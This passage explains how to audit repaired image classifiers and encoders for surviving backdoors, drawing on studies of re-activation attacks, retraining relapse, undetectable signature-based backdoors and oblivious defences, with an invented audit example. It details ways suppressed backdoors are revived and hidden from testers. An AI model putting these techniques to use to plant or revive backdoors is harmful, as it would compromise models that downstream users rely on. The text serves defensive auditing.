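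Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for such leftovers inside repaired image classifiers. They took the neurons that the trigger affects most in the backdoored model $A$ and recorded how the same neurons respond to triggered images in the repaired model $D$ and in a clean model $C$. If $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the responses of $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, their "backdoor existence coefficient" over $N$ layers is

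$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 in the repaired model and 0.2 in the clean model, its coefficient is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The coefficient stayed high in many classifiers whose attack success was near zero. It was especially high after feature shift tuning (FST) and lower after the unlearning methods I-BAU and SAU.

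Some of that similarity may be unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired model inherits its neurons from the backdoored one, while neurons at the same positions in a separately trained clean model may have different functions. Auditors can rarely compute the coefficient anyway, because it requires the trigger and a clean counterpart. They have to test behaviour instead, first with checks that leave the encoder unchanged and then by retraining copies of it. Each result should be compared with the same measurement on an encoder that was never poisoned.

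### Several downstream tasks

The auditor first trains new heads for several tasks on the repaired encoder and tests them with the recovered trigger. Testing only one head could miss a backdoor that remains in the encoder, because such a backdoor doesn't affect every head. At least one task should include the suspected target class, and at least one should use images unlike those used in the repair.

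She can also compare each image's feature vector with and without the trigger. This needs no labels, so she can include kinds of images for which she has no labelled task. A small average shift is reassuring but not conclusive, since it may still change some heads' outputs.

If the known trigger works on one task, the backdoor is still there, but its failure on a handful of tasks is little evidence about the rest. If the backdoor survives in a tenth of all possible tasks, five tasks chosen at random will all miss it with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. A tester would need 29 random tasks for a 95% chance of finding it.

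### Altered triggers

Next, the auditor moves the trigger, resizes it, changes its colour and makes it stronger. She can also search for a small change that makes the trigger work again.

Zhu and his co-authors ran such searches on CIFAR-10 classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. They added the same change to every triggered image, altering each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average attack success rates for four of the six repairs they tested. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that makes the model's error less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

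| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

A well-chosen pattern can fool almost any image classifier, with or without a backdoor, so these numbers alone don't show that a backdoor survived. When the same search had access to the model's weights, it succeeded 85.00% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 classifiers of this type and 93.92% on repaired ones. When it could only query the model, the rates were 56.98% and 59.93%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence of a surviving backdoor. The evidence for one is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the search with access to the weights succeeded 39.76% of the time on clean classifiers and 71.04% on repaired ones.

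An attacker may not need access to the repaired model at all. Triggers altered on models with three other repairs worked 80.55% of the time against SAU and 70.33% against FST. (The published column for FT-SAM repeats the I-BAU figures from the search with known weights, so it is probably a copying error.)

Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 and four kinds of trigger. After ordinary training on clean pairs, average attack success on ImageNet was 56.84% with the original trigger and 92.08% with an altered one. After CleanCLIP, it was 26.84% and 80.46%. Alterations prepared on other models gave 91.71% after ordinary training and 70.19% after CleanCLIP. The main CLIP comparison has no clean CLIP model as a control, so it doesn't show whether the altered triggers revived a backdoor or exploited CLIP's ordinary weakness to such patterns.

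### Triggers that the repair never used

A repair built around one trigger may leave others at least partly working, as happened when Mudjacking repaired an encoder with two triggers. The auditor should therefore search the repaired encoder for triggers again, preferably with a method that can find other kinds of trigger.

A defender can also test the repair procedure on a copy of a clean encoder. She plants several backdoors in the copy, gives the procedure only one of the triggers, and then checks whether the others still work. The result may not carry over to the suspect encoder, whose attacker may have used a different kind of trigger. Planting extra backdoors in the suspect encoder itself would confound the test, because unlearning one backdoor can suppress another.

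### Further training

Retraining is the most demanding check. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The comparison included "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The BTI method reconstructs the trigger and then unlearns it.

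The table averages attack success over four backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers with 5% poisoned training data.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |

This is much stronger evidence of suppression than the altered triggers provide, because the same training barely affected the clean models. However, with ten BadNets images instead of five, clean models also began to learn the backdoor, so the test could no longer distinguish them from repaired models.

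To explain the relapse, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions. For most repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mix. After exact purification, attack success stayed low until that share passed 80%. Most repairs had apparently left the weights close to those of the backdoored model, so a few training steps could bring the backdoor back.

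Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), trains on clean images and on images with a recovered trigger and correct labels. It computes each gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ sets how far back to look. In the table's setting, PAM's average attack success rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after retraining, and clean accuracy was about two points below the backdoored model's. The paper's text puts average success after retraining below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its results for Tiny ImageNet average 7.48%. The team also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, and a defender wouldn't know which attack she faced. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by clean accuracy instead.

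A second experiment revived backdoors without retraining the repaired model. Small changes tailored to each triggered image raised attack success by about 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models. This difference is partly due to how the changes were found, because the search penalised those that also worked on the exactly purified model. The search also used a retrained copy of the repaired model as a guide.

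In the 2026 paper on catastrophic forgetting, a different Zhu and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models repaired with BTI, adversarial neuron pruning and SAU. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, but again stayed low in clean models. The team claims that its method, BI-BAU, withstands such attacks and also works on image-text models.

These retraining results come from classifiers. For encoders, the closest evidence is the *Poison-then-Hide* attack, whose hidden backdoor returned when users fine-tuned on clean data. An auditor should therefore check whether the backdoor returns after retraining, both with and without triggered images in the retraining data.

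An attacker can similarly activate a dormant or weak backdoor by requesting that a model unlearn certain training images. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) showed this on image classifiers.

### Why relapse matters more for an encoder

The owner of a classifier can test the model she will actually use, but the provider of an encoder cannot test the models its clients will use, because each client chooses her own images, learning rate and number of layers to retrain, and the provider sees none of these choices. Suppose each client independently has a 2% chance of collecting a few triggered images with the attacker's label. With 100 clients, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

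A backdoor can return even when a client trains only a head and leaves the repaired encoder's weights unchanged. If the encoder still gives triggered images slightly different vectors, the head can learn that difference from poisoned labels. The auditor should therefore test head-only training on data with a few triggered images, as well as retraining the whole encoder.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

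An encoder could pass all these checks and still have a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attacker who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, she can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in practical time (formally, polynomial time) can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

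Their most general construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its answer when the signature is valid. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature and triggering the backdoor.

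| The backdoor is hidden from | Type of classifier | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can only query the model | Any | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert |
| Anyone, even with the weights and training data | One hidden layer of random Fourier features (cosines with random weights) | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Anyone, even with the weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, is hard |

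Fine-tuning may not help either. The paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, whose weights never change under gradient descent. A defender with access to the weights would notice, however, that every gradient is zero. It is an open question whether backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights can also survive gradient descent.

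The proofs concern classifiers that output labels, so they don't formally cover encoders. The signature construction would probably work for encoders too, since a valid signature could change a feature vector as easily as a label. The other two results apply to networks with one hidden layer and random features, which are far simpler than a pre-trained ResNet or CLIP. These results don't show that BadEncoder or the other attacks on encoders are undetectable, and DECREE found most of the backdoors it was tested on.

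The 2022 paper also proposes averaging the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, a defence that needs no detection. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. Noise also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. When Zhu, Liang and Wu added noise of up to 0.05 to each query on the classifier repaired with FT-SAM, clean accuracy was only 70.12%, and the altered trigger still worked 74.57% of the time.

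### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their methods compute the answer for a given input from the model's answers on random inputs, rather than relying on its answer for that input. The attacker can't have corrupted many of the answers on random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

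Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, and the attacker has made the model output 90 at position 0. The defender queries the model at positions 2 and 3 on a line through that point and gets 5 and 7. The output rises by 2 per step, so the value at 0 should be 1. She repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers don't change the result.

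This process amplifies small errors. If the answer at position 3 were 7.1, the estimate at 0 would be 0.8, which doubles the error from 0.1 to 0.2. For inputs with $n$ numbers, the basic theorem guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ only if the model's error on most inputs is at most $\delta/(20n)$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a model accurate to about 0.0000016 on most inputs.

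The methods work without access to the weights or cryptographic assumptions, but they need a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check on random samples. The true outputs must also be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). The main theorems assume uniformly distributed inputs.

These guarantees do not cover encoders. An encoder's feature vector has no correct value to compare it with, photographs are not uniformly distributed over all possible pixel values, and nobody expects a label such as "dog" to be a linear function of pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work for broader families of real-world data.

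### Auditing one repaired encoder

Suppose a provider has repaired an image encoder after a client reported a white-square trigger, and an auditor compares it with a never-poisoned encoder of the same design. The numbers here are invented. On a ten-class photo task, the repaired encoder's accuracy is 77% on clean images and 74% on triggered images, compared with 78% and 76% for the never-poisoned encoder. The table gives attack success rates, each measured on 1,000 triggered images.

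| Check | Repaired encoder | Never-poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, recovered trigger | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, recovered trigger | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Digits, recovered trigger | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Digits, trigger in another corner | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Photos, trigger altered by a search | 71% | 58% |
| Photos, pattern from a fresh trigger search | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Photos, after fine-tuning on clean images | 4.1% | 2.3% |
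| Photos, after fine-tuning with five triggered images in 1,000 | 81% | 6% |

The encoder would have passed if it had been tested only on the photo and traffic-sign tasks, where the differences of 0.2 points amount to two images in 1,000, well within chance. On digits, the gap of 2.9 points is about three times its standard error of 0.9, so the trigger probably still has some effect there. Moving the trigger to another corner widens the gap.

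Only 13 points of the altered trigger's 71% count against the repair, because the other 58 also occur without a backdoor. The gap after clean fine-tuning is 1.8 points with a standard error of 0.8, and the auditor should repeat that run with other random seeds before relying on the result.

When both encoders are fine-tuned with five triggered images, the repaired one relearns the backdoor and the never-poisoned one doesn't, so the repair suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The auditor rejects the encoder. The provider repairs it again, adding digit images and placing the recovered trigger at random positions. The auditor then repeats every check, using some images and trigger variants that the new repair didn't use.

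Suppose the fine-tuning test now gives 8% against 6%, and the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The provider could then release the encoder with a list of the tasks, triggers and training settings tested. If she suspects that whoever trained the original weights built in a signature-style backdoor, she should replace the encoder instead, because such a backdoor could pass every check in the table.
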